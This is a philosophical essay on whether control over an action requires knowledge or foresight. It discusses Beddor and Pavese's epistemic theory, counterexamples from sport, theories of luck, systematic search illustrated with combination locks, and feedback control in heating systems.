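Their Epistemic Theory of Control, as Carter and Shepherd quote it, has two clauses. Where X is any action and t a time, someone controls her doing of X at t if and only if

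1. she knows, at t, that she is doing X, and
2. she has this knowledge in virtue of exercising her knowledge of how to do X.

Beddor and Pavese also hold that we control whatever we do intentionally, so on their view we know what we are doing whenever we act intentionally. The second clause is needed because a man who trips may realise halfway down that he is falling without gaining any control over the fall.

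In support of the theory, Beddor and Pavese describe the goddess Artemis shooting at what looks like a deer but is a lifelike papier-mâché statue. Her arrow goes through it and kills a real deer that happens to be standing behind it. Artemis believes that she is shooting a deer, and she is, but this is too much of a coincidence for her belief to count as knowledge. She also does not seem to control the killing of the deer. They infer that she lacks control because she lacks knowledge.

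Carter and Shepherd first ask whether this explains control or presupposes it. To exercise knowledge of how to do something, an agent has to carry out an intention, but an intention can cause the intended movements in the wrong way, as in Davidson's example of the nervous climber. The theory therefore needs an account of what it is to carry out an intention in the right way. The most natural answer is "with control", which makes the definition circular.

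One way to avoid the circle draws on Ernest Sosa, who treats the relation between a competence and the successes that manifest it as one that cannot be explained further. Knowing how to do something could be a competence in this sense, and an agent would control her action when it manifests that competence. Carter and Shepherd allow that this would not be circular, but worry that the competence would then explain everything and control would add nothing. The charge of circularity shows that Beddor and Pavese still have to explain how knowledge guides an action, not that their theory is false. How knowledge guides the action may explain more about control than the knowledge itself does.

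### Control without knowledge

The case of Artemis shows only that she lacked both control and knowledge. Carter and Shepherd change the case to separate the two. Artemis now sees ten real deer, picks one and hits it with a skilful shot. Unknown to her, invisible force fields protect the other nine. She might easily have aimed at one of those and believed just as firmly that she was shooting a deer. Many epistemologists hold that a belief is knowledge only if it is safe, which means roughly that it could not easily have been false. By that standard Artemis does not know that she is shooting a deer, but nothing seems wrong with her control over the shot.

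They find the same pattern in Sosa's example of Simone, a trainee pilot. Her instructors strap sleeping trainees into their seats and wake them in either a real aircraft or a simulator that is indistinguishable from the inside. Today Simone is in a real aircraft, and she hits her targets. She could easily have been shooting at simulated targets while believing they were real, so perhaps she does not know that she is hitting real ones. Yet she controls her shots far better than a novice in the same seat would.

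Beddor and Pavese could say that Simone lacks control because she could so easily have been in the simulator. Carter and Shepherd reply with a dancer who is halfway through the macarena when, on the other side of the world, a maniac tosses a coin to decide whether to blow up the planet. Her dance could easily have been cut short, but she is in full control of her steps. Beddor and Pavese could instead say that Simone knows she is hitting real targets. This seems quite defensible, since Carter and Shepherd themselves cite studies in which most people without training in epistemology attribute knowledge in such cases. So Simone is a good counterexample only for those who already think that knowledge must be safe.

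Difficult tasks provide counterexamples that do not depend on safety. Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies but with no confidence that he is succeeding. Davidson said that if the man is succeeding, he is certainly doing it intentionally. Thompson compares the man to someone who buys a lottery ticket, and Small compares him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. Shepherd and Carter reply that the copier's odds are much better than a lottery player's. But they admit that Davidson tells us too little about how much control the man has, so they turn to professional sport, where success rates are recorded.

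In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official turns at bat, compared with a league average of about 26 per cent. Shepherd and Carter think that he got many of these hits intentionally, although he could not usually have known as he swung that he was getting one. They suggest that a way of forming beliefs has to be right about nine times in ten to yield knowledge. Carter and Shepherd apply the point to control. The footballer Megan Rapinoe put 48 per cent of her shots on target, not counting penalties. In one season the golfer Justin Rose holed 43 per cent of his putts from 10 to 15 feet, the best figure on the PGA tour. Both are among the best in the world at these things, so if anyone has a good deal of control over them, they do. But each fails more often than not, so it is hard to see how either could know, during an attempt, that it is succeeding.

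Someone might answer that Rose controls his stroke but not whether the ball goes in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Hales similarly claims that even the best batter in history does not control whether he hits the ball, because so much depends on the pitch and other things outside his control. The encyclopedia replies that Hales has raised the standard for control unfairly. It would also be odd to say that Rose still had no control if he practised until he holed 60 per cent of these putts, since he would surely have gained control over where the ball ends up.

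A better reply is that an agent can gain the knowledge while acting. Shepherd and Carter allow that Pujols might sometimes see a pitch early and clearly enough to know he is getting a hit. But it is implausible that he has control only then, since he brings the same trained eye and swing to other pitches.

### Knowing the means, the odds or the method

Beddor and Pavese offer a weaker condition as a fallback. An agent who controls her doing of X must be doing something in order to do X, and must know, through her know-how, that she is doing that thing. She need not know that she is doing X. Pavese develops this idea into an account of intentional action and argues for it independently of the carbon-copy and baseball cases. Suppose a clown who tumbles for a living trips over his long trousers on the stairs down to the stage. Thanks to his training, he recognises at once that he is tumbling,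 but he is not tumbling intentionally. He does not know that he is moving in certain ways *in order to* tumble, because he is not moving for that purpose.

On this account, Davidson's man can be unsure whether he is making the copies as long as he knows that he is pressing hard in order to make them. Pujols can know that he is swinging in a certain way in order to hit the ball out of the field, even if he has no idea whether he is hitting a home run.

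Carter and Shepherd reply that the means can be as risky as the end. Rapinoe may try to score by putting a certain spin on the ball, and get the spin right only 65 per cent of the time. If Pavese then says that Rapinoe at least knows that she is kicking the ball, they answer that even a basic action might fail too often for her to know that she is doing it. This is hard to believe of a professional footballer. A hospital patient is a better example. A drug has paralysed his hand and removed all feeling from it. Such drugs usually last well past noon, but bad information leads him to believe that this one will wear off by then. It does, and at noon, without looking, he clenches his fist. He has no good reason to believe that he is clenching it, and he isn't doing anything more basic in order to clench it. Still, he seems to control his hand. Beddor and Pavese say that without any feedback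 it is less clear that he clenches it intentionally. But Carter and Shepherd point out that people who have permanently lost feeling in a hand can clench it at will.

Pavese has also suggested that the knowledge could be about probabilities. An archer who hits the target intentionally may not know that he is hitting it, since a gust of wind could easily spoil the shot, but he can know that shooting in this way is likely enough to work. Shepherd and Carter respond with the example of Ticha, a basketball player who makes half of her shots from a certain spot but believes that she makes a quarter. They say that she scores intentionally even though her belief about her chances is false.

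The example is not decisive, because Pavese allows what counts as sufficiently likely to vary with the task, and one chance in four may be sufficient for a hard shot. In that case Ticha is wrong about the figure but right that her chances are good enough. The example would refute the suggestion if she believed she had almost no chance of scoring but still scored half the time. Such people are rarer, though the nurse who remembers only her misses comes close.

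The condition about means no longer supports the foresight requirement. A man can know that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies without being able to predict that he will make ten, or even five. Pavese requires more for *full* control. Someone who has not studied can know that she is filling in answers in order to take an exam, yet have little control over how it goes. To have full control, she must know, or be in a position to know, as she comes to each part of the task, that she is doing it as a means of making progress on the whole. Pavese argues that she can meet this condition if she represents the task as a procedure she is able to carry out, broken down into the simplest operations she can perform. This does involve some looking ahead, since she has to see how each step leads to the next.

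The remaining option is to require only knowledge of how to do something, not knowledge of what one is doing. Kearl defends such a requirement for intentional action. Billy the cyclist is wrong about how he turns, but he knows how to turn in the sense Kearl requires. His brother Willy, who has memorised Billy's mistaken advice but never ridden a bicycle, might get on and manage a right turn by luck. Kearl holds that Billy turns intentionally and Willy does not, because only Billy knows how to turn.

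Whether this is a requirement of knowledge depends on what knowing how is. If it is a practical ability, then according to Carter and Shepherd the know-how required for control is most plausibly the same thing as control, and the reliability account already includes it. If it is knowledge of a fact, that a certain way of doing something works, they give counterexamples to the claim that control requires it. In one, Charlie changes a light bulb with perfect control by following a booklet whose instructions are correct only because of a lucky printing error, so his belief about how to do it is true by luck. In another, a skilled baseball hitter facing a softball pitcher for the first time may have no opinion on whether his usual method will work against her underhand delivery. He uses it anyway, for want of a better idea, and it works fairly well, so he had the ability before he knew that the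 method would work.

Carter and Shepherd conclude that control usually explains knowing how to do something, rather than the reverse. In one example, Jim has heard of three routes up a climbing wall and believes that he can climb all of them, but he is able to climb only one. He knows how to get up the wall by that route alone, because it is the only one on which he has enough control.

### Two separate thresholds

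Kelley explains why counterexamples to these theories keep turning up. A belief counts as knowledge only when the believer has enough of what Kelley calls warrant, such as evidence or reliability. An action counts as intentional only when the agent has enough control over it. Warrant and control both come in degrees, so knowledge and intentional action each have a threshold. If intentional action always involved knowledge, every action that met the threshold for control would have to come with a belief that met the threshold for warrant, and nobody has explained why that should be so.

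Kelley makes the same objection to the version about means, which Pavese also proposed in conversation. An agent whose beliefs about each of her means are true and well supported but fall just short of knowledge presumably has only slightly less control than someone who knows. It is hard to see why that much control could never be enough.

Kelley also argues that the thresholds differ because practical and moral considerations affect them differently. Thomas Nadelhoffer gave 40 students three stories about Fred, who has to guess a ten-digit code and gets it right by luck. 67 per cent said that Fred entered the right code intentionally when he was trying to blow up a nuclear reactor, compared with 38 per cent when he was trying to prevent an explosion and 20 per cent when he was trying to win a million dollars. Kelley takes such results to suggest that high moral stakes lower the amount of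 control that an intentional action requires. But high stakes do not make it easier to know things. If anything, Fred would need better evidence than usual before treating it as settled that he was entering the code that would save thousands of people.

The experiment only weakly supports this. If all codes are equally likely, Fred's chance of guessing correctly is one in ten billion in every story, so a threshold low enough to include him would exclude almost no one. It is at least as likely that the students were using "intentionally" to express blame. But Kelley's main point does not depend on the experiment. Those who say knowledge is required need to show why enough control must always come with it, and athletes with middling success rates give us reason to doubt that it does.

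### What the requirements would ask of trial and error

Kearl gives a very small example of trial and error. You want to make copies on an old office machine. You know that one of its two buttons copies and the other scans, but you cannot remember which is which. You press the red one, and copies come out.

On Levy's condition, you did not control this result when you pressed the button, because you did not know that pressing it would produce copies. If the machine had started to scan instead, you would have learned that the green button makes copies, and that knowledge would have given you control. You also knew at the outset that pressing one button and then, if necessary, the other would work. If Levy's condition allowed a planned series of actions in place of a single basic action, you would have met it from the beginning. You would have needed a result prediction for the series, but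 no step prediction for either button. The "how" clause would also require you to know what goes on inside the machine, but the example of the driver with her dwarf is a good reason to drop that clause.

The Epistemic Theory of Control is stricter about the moment of action. To control making copies, you must know that you are making them as you press the red button, and you cannot know this until you see what the machine does. At most you control pressing the button and trying to find out what it does. If "getting some copies made" describes the whole activity, and you know that one of the buttons will work, you might know throughout that you are doing this. On Small's understanding, such knowledge again includes a result prediction.

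The condition about means is easy to meet. You have to know that you are pressing the button in order to make copies, and almost anyone who tries something on purpose knows that much. Pavese's standard for full control is higher, but a person working by trial and error could still meet it. She would need to know at each stage what the current attempt is for, and a failed attempt can still be a means to her goal if she learns from it what to try next.

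But knowing what an attempt is for does not give anyone control over its result. Kearl discusses a case from Kieran Setiya in which a man has to defuse a bomb and has no idea what any of the coloured wires does. He disconnects the red one, and the timer stops. Setiya thinks that he defused the bomb intentionally, while Kearl is inclined to compare him to a novice who hits the bullseye with his first dart. Either way, the man knew that he was disconnecting the red wire to defuse the bomb. He was no more ignorant about the wires than you were about the buttons. But you could have pressed the other button if the first had failed, whereas he might not have had the chance to try another wire.

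## Luck, skill and success by systematic search

The man who stopped the bomb by disconnecting a wire he knew nothing about would probably call himself lucky. If his ignorance made him lucky, then anyone who succeeds without foreseeing it would seem to be lucky too. Since luck seems to exclude control, this would be a new argument for the foresight requirement. It would imply that the engineers were lucky, and so not in control, each time a change they tried happened to raise the metric.

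A theory of luck proposed by Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen supports this reasoning. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, an event that affects someone's interests is lucky for her if and only if, just before it happened, she was not in a position to know that it would. But the encyclopedia also gives a counterexample, in which a demon who can calculate the whole future tells a ticket holder, during a fair lottery draw, that she is about to win. She now knows that she will win, but she is no less lucky to be holding that ticket.

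Success can also come as a surprise without being lucky. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, describes a dancer who has managed a difficult move in practice but is so nervous at the recital that she greatly overestimates her chance of failing. She hopes for luck and performs the move perfectly. Her success may surprise her, but it was not luck. In another example, a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up. He has a five in six chance of winning, so a win would hardly surprise him, but it would be sheer luck.

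### What luck is

On the simplest of the main theories, a significant event is lucky for someone if and only if it is beyond her control. The sunrise is a problem for this theory, since it is beyond our control but not a matter of luck. We also cannot use the theory to decide whether the engineers control their metric, because we would need to know that before we could say whether they were lucky.

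Duncan Pritchard's theory defines luck using possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone, and does not mention control. A possible world is close if it differs only slightly from the actual one. A significant event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide proportion of the close worlds where the relevant initial conditions are the same. By "wide" Pritchard means at least approaching half. A lottery win is lucky because, with the same ticket and the same odds, the winner would have lost if the balls had moved slightly differently. Philosophers call an event modally fragile if it could so easily have failed to happen.

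E. J. Coffman and Neil Levy combine the two ideas. For Coffman, roughly, a lucky event is beyond the agent's control and fails to happen in at least half of the close worlds, those that a small change could have produced. Levy sets no fixed proportion, and holds that the more an event matters to someone, the fewer close worlds it has to fail in to count as lucky. This explains why a person who survives Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers is lucky, while someone who wins a dollar at the same odds is not. Coffman objects that Levy's account would also make us lucky each time we survive a flight.

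The combined theories can explain why the reckless driver at the parade was not unlucky to hit someone. Given the crowds, she would have hit someone in most close worlds. But Levy denies that she controlled this outcome, so showing that a result was not due to luck does not show that anyone controlled it.

McKinnon (2013), in *Getting Luck Properly Under Control*, compares an agent's attempts to a series of wagers and defines luck as the difference between the actual outcomes and their expected value. If a basketball player is expected to make 90 per cent of her free throws and makes 95 out of 100, her skill accounts for 90 of them and good luck for the other five. If she makes 85, she has had bad luck. McKinnon holds that we can know that five of the 95 were lucky but not which five. She also argues that people who act skilfully deserve the same credit whether or not they succeed.

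A hybrid account from April 2026 makes skill central in another way, by distinguishing events that are based on skill from events that are not. It uses this distinction to explain cases such as fair and rigged lottery wins, finds of buried treasure, and luck in sport. On such an account, the focus in the engineers' case would shift from what they foresaw to whether raising a metric by testing changes is a skill.

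### Lucky to have the chance

Some cases are too easy to help us choose between these theories. If someone pulls the lever of an honest slot machine and wins the jackpot, he had no control over the result, would have lost in nearly every close world, and won far more than the expected return on one pull.

Jennifer Lackey gives a harder case, in which a demolition worker has designed a system to blow up a warehouse. A mouse has chewed through the wires without the worker's knowledge. When she presses the button, the warehouse comes down only because something accidentally restores the current. Lackey says that the explosion was both lucky and under the worker's control. If Lackey is right, luck does not require lack of control, and both the simplest theory and the combined ones are false.

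Coffman replies that Lackey assumes that an act is a matter of luck if the conditions that allow it are. His counterexample is a lifeguard who mistakenly goes to work much too early and sees a swimmer drowning. She is lucky to be in a position to save the swimmer, but if she does it competently, she does not save him by luck. Levy makes the same point about a man who tells a lie just as lightning strikes nearby. The lightning could easily have struck him, so he is lucky to be in a position to lie, but his lying is not a matter of luck.

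This reply is surely right about the lifeguard, and it is useful for thinking about trial and error. A team may be lucky that somebody thought of a good idea without being lucky to recognise it as good when testing it. The reply is less convincing about the demolition worker. Unlike the lifeguard, who could see the swimmer and respond to what she saw, the worker knew nothing about the wires or the current, and would have pressed the button in the same way if the current had stayed off.

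Broncano-Berrocal's *Luck as Risk* distinguishes two kinds of control that help to explain why the worker seems both lucky and in control. An agent has effective control over something when she competently brings it to a desired state, usually by causally influencing it, as a footballer does with the ball when he dribbles past defenders. She has tracking control when she actively monitors whether it is in the desired state and so is in a position to act if it isn't. A vigilant pilot has tracking control over an aircraft on autopilot, although she isn't steering it. The worker exercised effective control by pressing the button, but she seems lucky because she hadn't checked the wires and so lacked tracking control.

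The explanation also fits the worker's success rate. In most cases where a mouse has chewed through the wires, she would press the button and nothing would happen. If she had tested the circuit and repaired any fault before pressing the button, she would nearly always have succeeded, without needing to predict what the mouse would do.

Foresight matters more when an agent can neither influence an event nor wait to see what happens. Broncano-Berrocal mentions farmers, who have no effective control over the sun but can sow their crops because they can count on enough of it in the coming months. Wayne Riggs describes two prisoners awaiting execution. Only one knows that a solar eclipse is due at that hour and that their captors take eclipses as a divine order to stop sacrifices. Both are released, but Riggs says that only the prisoner who didn't know is lucky, because the other was in a position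 to exploit the eclipse. These are good cases for the foresight requirement, though the farmers and the informed prisoner control at most what they gain from the sun and the eclipse. Someone who can act, look at the result and act again has another way to make success likely.

### Averages and skill

Theories of luck disagree about Hales's batter, who supposedly does not control whether he hits the ball. Suppose he gets a hit in 36 of every 100 turns at bat. In most close possible worlds, where the pitch is slightly different, he fails to get a hit, so Pritchard's theory seems to make every hit lucky. On McKinnon's view, a season at his expected rate involves no luck overall. McKinnon's view seems closer to the truth, since luck could hardly explain why he gets more hits than his rivals year after year.

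But McKinnon's view has a gap, at least if we attribute all success up to the expected rate to skill. Suppose a gambler's machine pays out on one pull in 20, and he wins exactly 50 times in 1,000 pulls. His results match the expected rate, but he has no skill at pulling the lever. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser's definition of skill, which Shepherd quotes, can fill this gap. They count someone as skilled at doing a thing in a certain way only if, when she intends to do it that way, she tends to succeed more than she would by chance alone. That includes the batter but not the gambler. The expected rate is how well an agent will do on average, and to find out how much of that is skill, we also have to know how well someone without the skill would do.

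Hales (2019), in *Moral Luck and Control*, argues that a success can involve both a high degree of control and a lot of chance. In 1941 Joe DiMaggio got a hit in a record 56 consecutive games. Samuel Arbesman and Steven Strogatz simulated the history of baseball 10,000 times under each of five models. They estimated a 20 to 50 per cent chance that any player would have such a streak, and DiMaggio was barely among the 50 players most likely to hold the record. Hales concludes that DiMaggio batted with superb control but was also very lucky, and says the same of holes-in-one. A professional's chance of a hole-in-one on a given hole is about 1 in 2,500, and an amateur's is about 1 in 12,500.

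These examples seem to combine high control with high chance only because they involve more than one outcome. The professional has a lot of control over her swing and a fair amount over whether the ball lands near the flag. She has very little over whether it drops into the hole, though five times as much as the amateur. DiMaggio likewise had more control over getting a hit in any one game than over getting one in 56 straight games. Hales warns that if we say experts lack control over such successes, we will end up saying nobody controls anything. But a golfer who has almost no control over getting a hole-in-one can still control whether her ball reaches the green.

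### A guessed code

Mele and Moser hold that an agent who does something intentionally must be guided by a plan, and that what happens must also either go roughly as her evidence indicates or manifest a reliable skill. They illustrate the evidence condition with Ann, who hands out blue admission slips to men and red ones to women at a concert hall. She gives Harry what she takes to be a blue slip, but it is white litmus paper that turns blue when he touches it. Harry gets the right slip only by coincidence. Finally, the reliability that would let an informed observer predict the agent's success must depend on the agent's own control. This excludes what they call statistically reliable luck, such as Mike's success in avoiding a double six.

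Fred, who guesses a ten-digit code in Nadelhoffer's stories, clearly fails to meet these conditions. He has a plan but no skill at guessing codes, and anyone who knew his situation would predict that he would fail. The success-rate measure leads to the same conclusion, because he would have typed a wrong code in almost any other circumstances.

Yet Quillien, in *Luck and intentional action*, reports that participants in one of Nadelhoffer's studies judged that an agent who guessed the code had intentionally prevented a nuclear explosion. In a case where a man named Fred was trying to prevent an explosion, however, most students did not say that he intentionally entered the right code. Philosophers call this pattern Kraemer's puzzle. In another example, Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison. It opens, and Bill dies.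 People tend to say that Joan intentionally killed Bill but deny that she intentionally opened box eight, although Bill would die if and only if box eight opened.

Quillien suggests that people are asking whether the agent's desire caused the outcome. If Joan had not wanted Bill dead, she would have left the lever alone and he would have lived. But if she had wanted to open box three instead, she would have pulled the same lever, and box eight might have opened anyway. Quillien admits that current theories of this kind do not easily explain the judgment about the nuclear explosion. But the idea helps show what is missing when someone guesses a code. Fred's wish to enter the right code explains why he typed ten digits, but not why he typed those ten, because the fact that they were correct did not affect his choice.

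### A lock with three dials

Suppose a woman wants to open a lock with three dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. Only one of the 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations opens it, and she doesn't know which.

If she can make only one guess, her chance of opening the lock is 1 in 1,000. If it opens, she was lucky and had almost no control over the outcome.

Someone who doesn't know the combination of a three-digit lock can start at 000 and go up by one each time, pulling on the lock after every change. If she keeps going and skips nothing, she is certain to open it. Her chance of opening it within n tries is n/1,000. At five seconds a try, the search takes at most 83 minutes and 20 seconds. If she has only an hour, she can make 720 tries and has a 72 per cent chance.

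Before she starts, each try has the same 0.1 per cent chance of being the one that works. As she eliminates combinations, the chance that the next one will work rises, but slowly:

| Combinations already eliminated | Chance that the next one works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 0.2% |
| 900 | 1% |
| 990 | 10% |
| 999 | 100% |

Someone who tries a lock's 1,000 combinations one by one can be sure that a particular try will work only if she has already eliminated the other 999. Until near the end, her best prediction is that the next combination will fail. Even so, she knows from the start that she will open the lock, provided that she has the time and is careful.

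Now suppose that the code is 000, so the lock opens at her first try. A person with only one guess might also have chosen 000. Both would have made the same movements and opened the lock, and neither could have predicted that this combination would work. But with any other code, the guesser would have failed, while the searcher would have gone on to the next combination. The guesser was therefore lucky to open the lock at all, while the searcher was lucky only to open it so soon. On average she would need 500.5 tries, and on McKinnon's view the difference between that average and the number she actually needs would be due to luck.

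Unlike Fred's guess, the search also stops at the right combination *because* it is the right one, since the lock then opens and she stops turning the dials. She does not need to know the combination beforehand, as long as she can recognise it when she reaches it.

Some of her success comes from being systematic and not just from making many attempts. If she chose a combination at random each time and kept no record, she would waste many tries on combinations she had already eliminated. Her chance of opening the lock in 1,000 tries would then be

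1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

and she would need about 4,600 tries to have a 99 per cent chance. By Mele and Moser's test, going through the combinations in order is a skill, if a very simple one, because it does better than chance.

Kirley's test for flukes gives a similar result. He suggests that a success is too lucky to be intentional when neither the agent's choice of means nor the way she carries it out can sensibly be called clever or stupid. It would be silly to praise the searcher for trying 417 before 418, but it is clever of her to go in order, and it would be stupid to skip a number. Kirley contrasts this kind of choice with that of Peter, a chess player who knows that one of two procedures will force checkmate but has forgotten which. Short of time, he picks one arbitrarily, and it works. Kirley says that Peter did not checkmate his opponent intentionally. If Peter could have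 tried the other procedure after a failure, his position would have been more like the searcher's.

Davidson's man with the carbon paper can also be in either position. If he has only one chance to write on the stack, he does not know whether he will make ten copies. But normally he could check the bottom sheet, remove the copies he had made and write again on the rest. As Kirley reports, Small observes that if the first attempt does not go all the way through, the man learns that he has not finished, rather than that he has failed. The woman at the lock learns the same thing each time she pulls and it stays shut.

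She needs far fewer tries if the lock gives her more information. Suppose each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, whatever the other two show. She can then solve one dial at a time, in at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 tries instead of 1,000. The difference grows quickly with the number of digits. If a machine had confirmed each digit of Fred's code separately, he could have found it within 100 tries. Without that feedback he would have needed up to ten billion, which would take about 317 years at one per second.

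Suppose instead that the lock does not click, and that it jams for good after three errors. Her three tries give her a chance of 3 in 1,000, or 0.3 per cent. If she succeeds, she will have been lucky again, although she is following the same routine as before. Clicks would not help much if every wrong position of a dial counted as an error, because she could make no more than two errors across all three dials. If she tries the digits of each dial in order from 0, she would open the lock for only ten of the 1,000 possible codes, a chance of 1 per cent.

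Control does not require predicting each step. A person with enough time to search systematically controls whether a lock opens, although she cannot say which try will open it.

A defender of the foresight requirement can accept all this and reply that the searcher does predict the result. She knows that one of the 1,000 combinations works, that the code will not change during her search, and that the lock will open when she reaches the right one, so she can predict that trying them all will open it. She therefore meets the requirement for the search as a whole, which explains why she seems to be in control and the guesser does not. This is a good reply, but it means the defender can no longer object to trial and error merely because its steps are unpredictable. He has to show that the person using it cannot predict where the whole process will end. That may be easier to show for engineers,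 who have no finite list of changes that is certain to contain an improvement.

### Not knowing that the search is exhaustive

The lock example does not show whether predicting the result is necessary, because the person who had the method could also predict that it would work. To separate the method from the prediction, suppose Ruth has inherited a locked box. Her uncle once told her to set all the dials to zero and keep counting up by one. She does not realize that this will take her through every combination, and she has no idea whether it will work. But she wants to open the box, has nothing better to try, and will in fact keep going until it opens.

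On the reliability account, Ruth has as much control over whether the box opens as someone who knows that the method is exhaustive. She has a goal and a plan that will open the box whatever the code is. Levy's condition implies that she lacks control, because she does not know of anything she could do that would open the box.

People's judgments differ across similar cases. Quillien describes a study by Mele and Fiery Cushman about Earl, an excellent bowler who believes the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. They are ordinary wooden pins, and he knocks them down easily. Most participants said he did so intentionally. But Pavese and Paul Henne told people about a game-show contestant who presses a button that is supposed to open one of ten doors at random. He wins a car if door three opens. Unknown to him, the button always opens door three. Participants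 denied that he opened it intentionally, even though he could not have failed.

Neither man expected to succeed, but both were certain or almost certain to. Quillien tentatively suggests that people treat the rigged button as abnormal and imagine what would have happened if it had worked properly. The cases also differ in that the contestant would have opened door three whichever door he wanted, while Earl could have missed the pins if he had wanted to. Ruth is like Earl in this respect, because she could leave the dials alone if she wanted the box to stay shut. Her own actions also make her method reliable, since she changes the combination, pulls on the lock, and stops when it opens.

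Kirley denies that a man knows how to win the lottery if a secret admirer at the lottery company will rig the draw in his favour whenever he plays. He would win every time, but he has no idea of the arrangement and is not disposed to rely on it. Ruth does rely on her method, even though she doubts it, so the example does not count against her. She is more like Kirley's mathematician, who suspects that a technique will prove a theorem but knows not to assume it will. If the technique works, Kirley thinks the mathematician may have known how to prove the theorem all along.

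So it seems that Ruth controls whether the box opens, but her ignorance makes that control easier to lose. After 300 failures, someone who understood the method would know that the code must be among the remaining 700 combinations, but Ruth might reasonably conclude that her uncle was wrong. If she would give up at that point, her chance of opening the box was never more than 30 per cent. She also doesn't know that skipping numbers matters, so she may not go back for any she misses. And even if she would persist and skip nothing, she has no basis for promising her brother that the box will be open by dinner.

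A defender of the foresight requirement could say that Ruth meets its weaker form, which requires only that an agent be *able* to predict the result, because she could work out that there are 1,000 combinations and that her method covers all of them. But working this out would not make her method more exhaustive. It would give her a reason to expect success and keep going, and if she would keep going anyway, the box will open even if she never works this out.

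## Control by feedback in machines and in people

Ruth learns little from a failed try, because her box stays shut whichever wrong combination she tries. Someone heating a room learns more each time she looks at the thermometer, because it shows her whether the room is too warm or too cold, and by how much. She therefore needs to predict much less than she would without it. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with steering machines and processes, can be used to calculate how much less.

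### Acting on a forecast and correcting errors

In open-loop control, a controller (a person or a device) acts without using any measurement of the result. In closed-loop control, it measures the result and uses the measurement to set its next action. Dennett's ball-thrower is an open-loop controller, and the operator of his radio-controlled aeroplane is a closed-loop one.

Take a simple heating system, in which

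y = u + d

Here y is the temperature of a room, u is the number of degrees a heater adds, and d is the temperature the room would have without the heater. Nobody knows d, which depends on the weather and how well the windows fit. The target, r, is 20 degrees.

An open-loop controller needs a forecast of d. If the owner thinks the unheated room would be at 15 degrees, she sets the heater to add 5 to reach 20. If the true figure is 12, the room ends up at 17. It stays three degrees too cold because she never looks at the thermometer to correct her mistake.

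A closed-loop controller can follow a rule instead. At each step it adds k times the last error to u, where the error is r − y and k is a fixed number. This raises the temperature by k times the error, so

next error = (1 − k) × last error

With k = 0.5, the error halves at every step. If the heater is off at first and the room is at 12 degrees, the errors are 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on. The rule doesn't use d, and it would work just as well if the room started at 5 degrees.

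Feedback control can also fail. Suppose an electrician has wired a heating and cooling unit backwards, so that raising u makes the room colder. With k = 0.5, every correction then makes the error 50% larger. Delay can also make the error grow. With k = 1.5, the controller overcorrects each time, so the room alternates between too cold and too warm, but the error still shrinks to zero if the readings are up to date. If each reading arrives one step late, the controller keeps responding to errors it has already corrected, and the swings get bigger.

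| Step | k = 0.5 | k = 0.5, effect reversed | k = 1.5, prompt readings | k = 1.5, readings one step late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | −4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 | −1 | −16 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 0.5 | −10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 60.75 | −0.25 | 14 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 91.125 | 0.125 | 29 |

A real heater would reach its limits long before the error got to 91 degrees. Any k between 0 and 2 eventually removes the error if readings are prompt, but k has to be below 1 if they arrive one step late, so smaller corrections can make up for the delay.

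The controller can do without a forecast of d if several conditions hold. More heat has to make the room warmer, and by roughly the expected amount. The readings have to arrive soon enough for the size of the corrections, and they have to be accurate, because feedback cannot correct an error in the thermometer. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the room will settle at 18. The controller also needs another chance to act after an error, which the man with the bomb may not have had.

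A thermostat works without any knowledge of how heating affects a room. A person at the dial normally knows that turning it up makes the room warmer, and someone who thinks control requires prediction could fairly call that a prediction. But it gives only the direction of the change. She can predict that the room will reach 20 degrees without being able to say how much heat that will take, so she can predict the result but very little about the steps that lead to it.

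Feedback can correct an error only after the error has occurred. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate this with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production only after the blood cools. But if someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, its blood warms without cooling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and trigger the response early. Conant and Ashby call correction by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since some variation always remains. Anticipating an error by responding to its cause gives the cow better control, but an animal with only the slower reflex would still have considerable control over its temperature.

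Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd have worked out how much a controller can gain by measuring. They use entropy, which is a measure, in bits, of how spread out the possible outcomes are. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, they prove that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

where the ΔH terms are the reductions in entropy that a closed-loop controller achieves and that the best open-loop one could achieve, and I is the information that the controller has about the state of the system. One bit of information buys at most one extra bit of order.

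*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains the theorem with a game. A computer secretly picks a string of five binary digits at random, and the player enters a string of her own. If the two match, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints the string it picked. The player tries to make the printed string as predictable as possible. Its entropy would be 5 bits if she had no influence. Without seeing any of the digits, she can lower it to 4.94 bits. If she sees the first digit before entering her string, she can lower it to 4.85, and if she sees all five, she can match the string every time and lower the entropy to zero. She gets nearly all of her control from looking at the present state, and the inequality does not require her to forecast a later one.

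### Finding the direction by trial

Someone who does not know which way round the heating unit is connected cannot safely use the rule above. But she could turn the dial a little, see whether the room gets warmer, and adjust it accordingly. Engineers have built a technique called extremum seeking on this idea. It suits problems where the goal is to make a quantity as large or as small as possible, rather than to reach a target value, and nobody knows which setting is best. The controller varies its setting slightly in both directions, measures the performance each time, and moves the setting in the direction that gave the better result.

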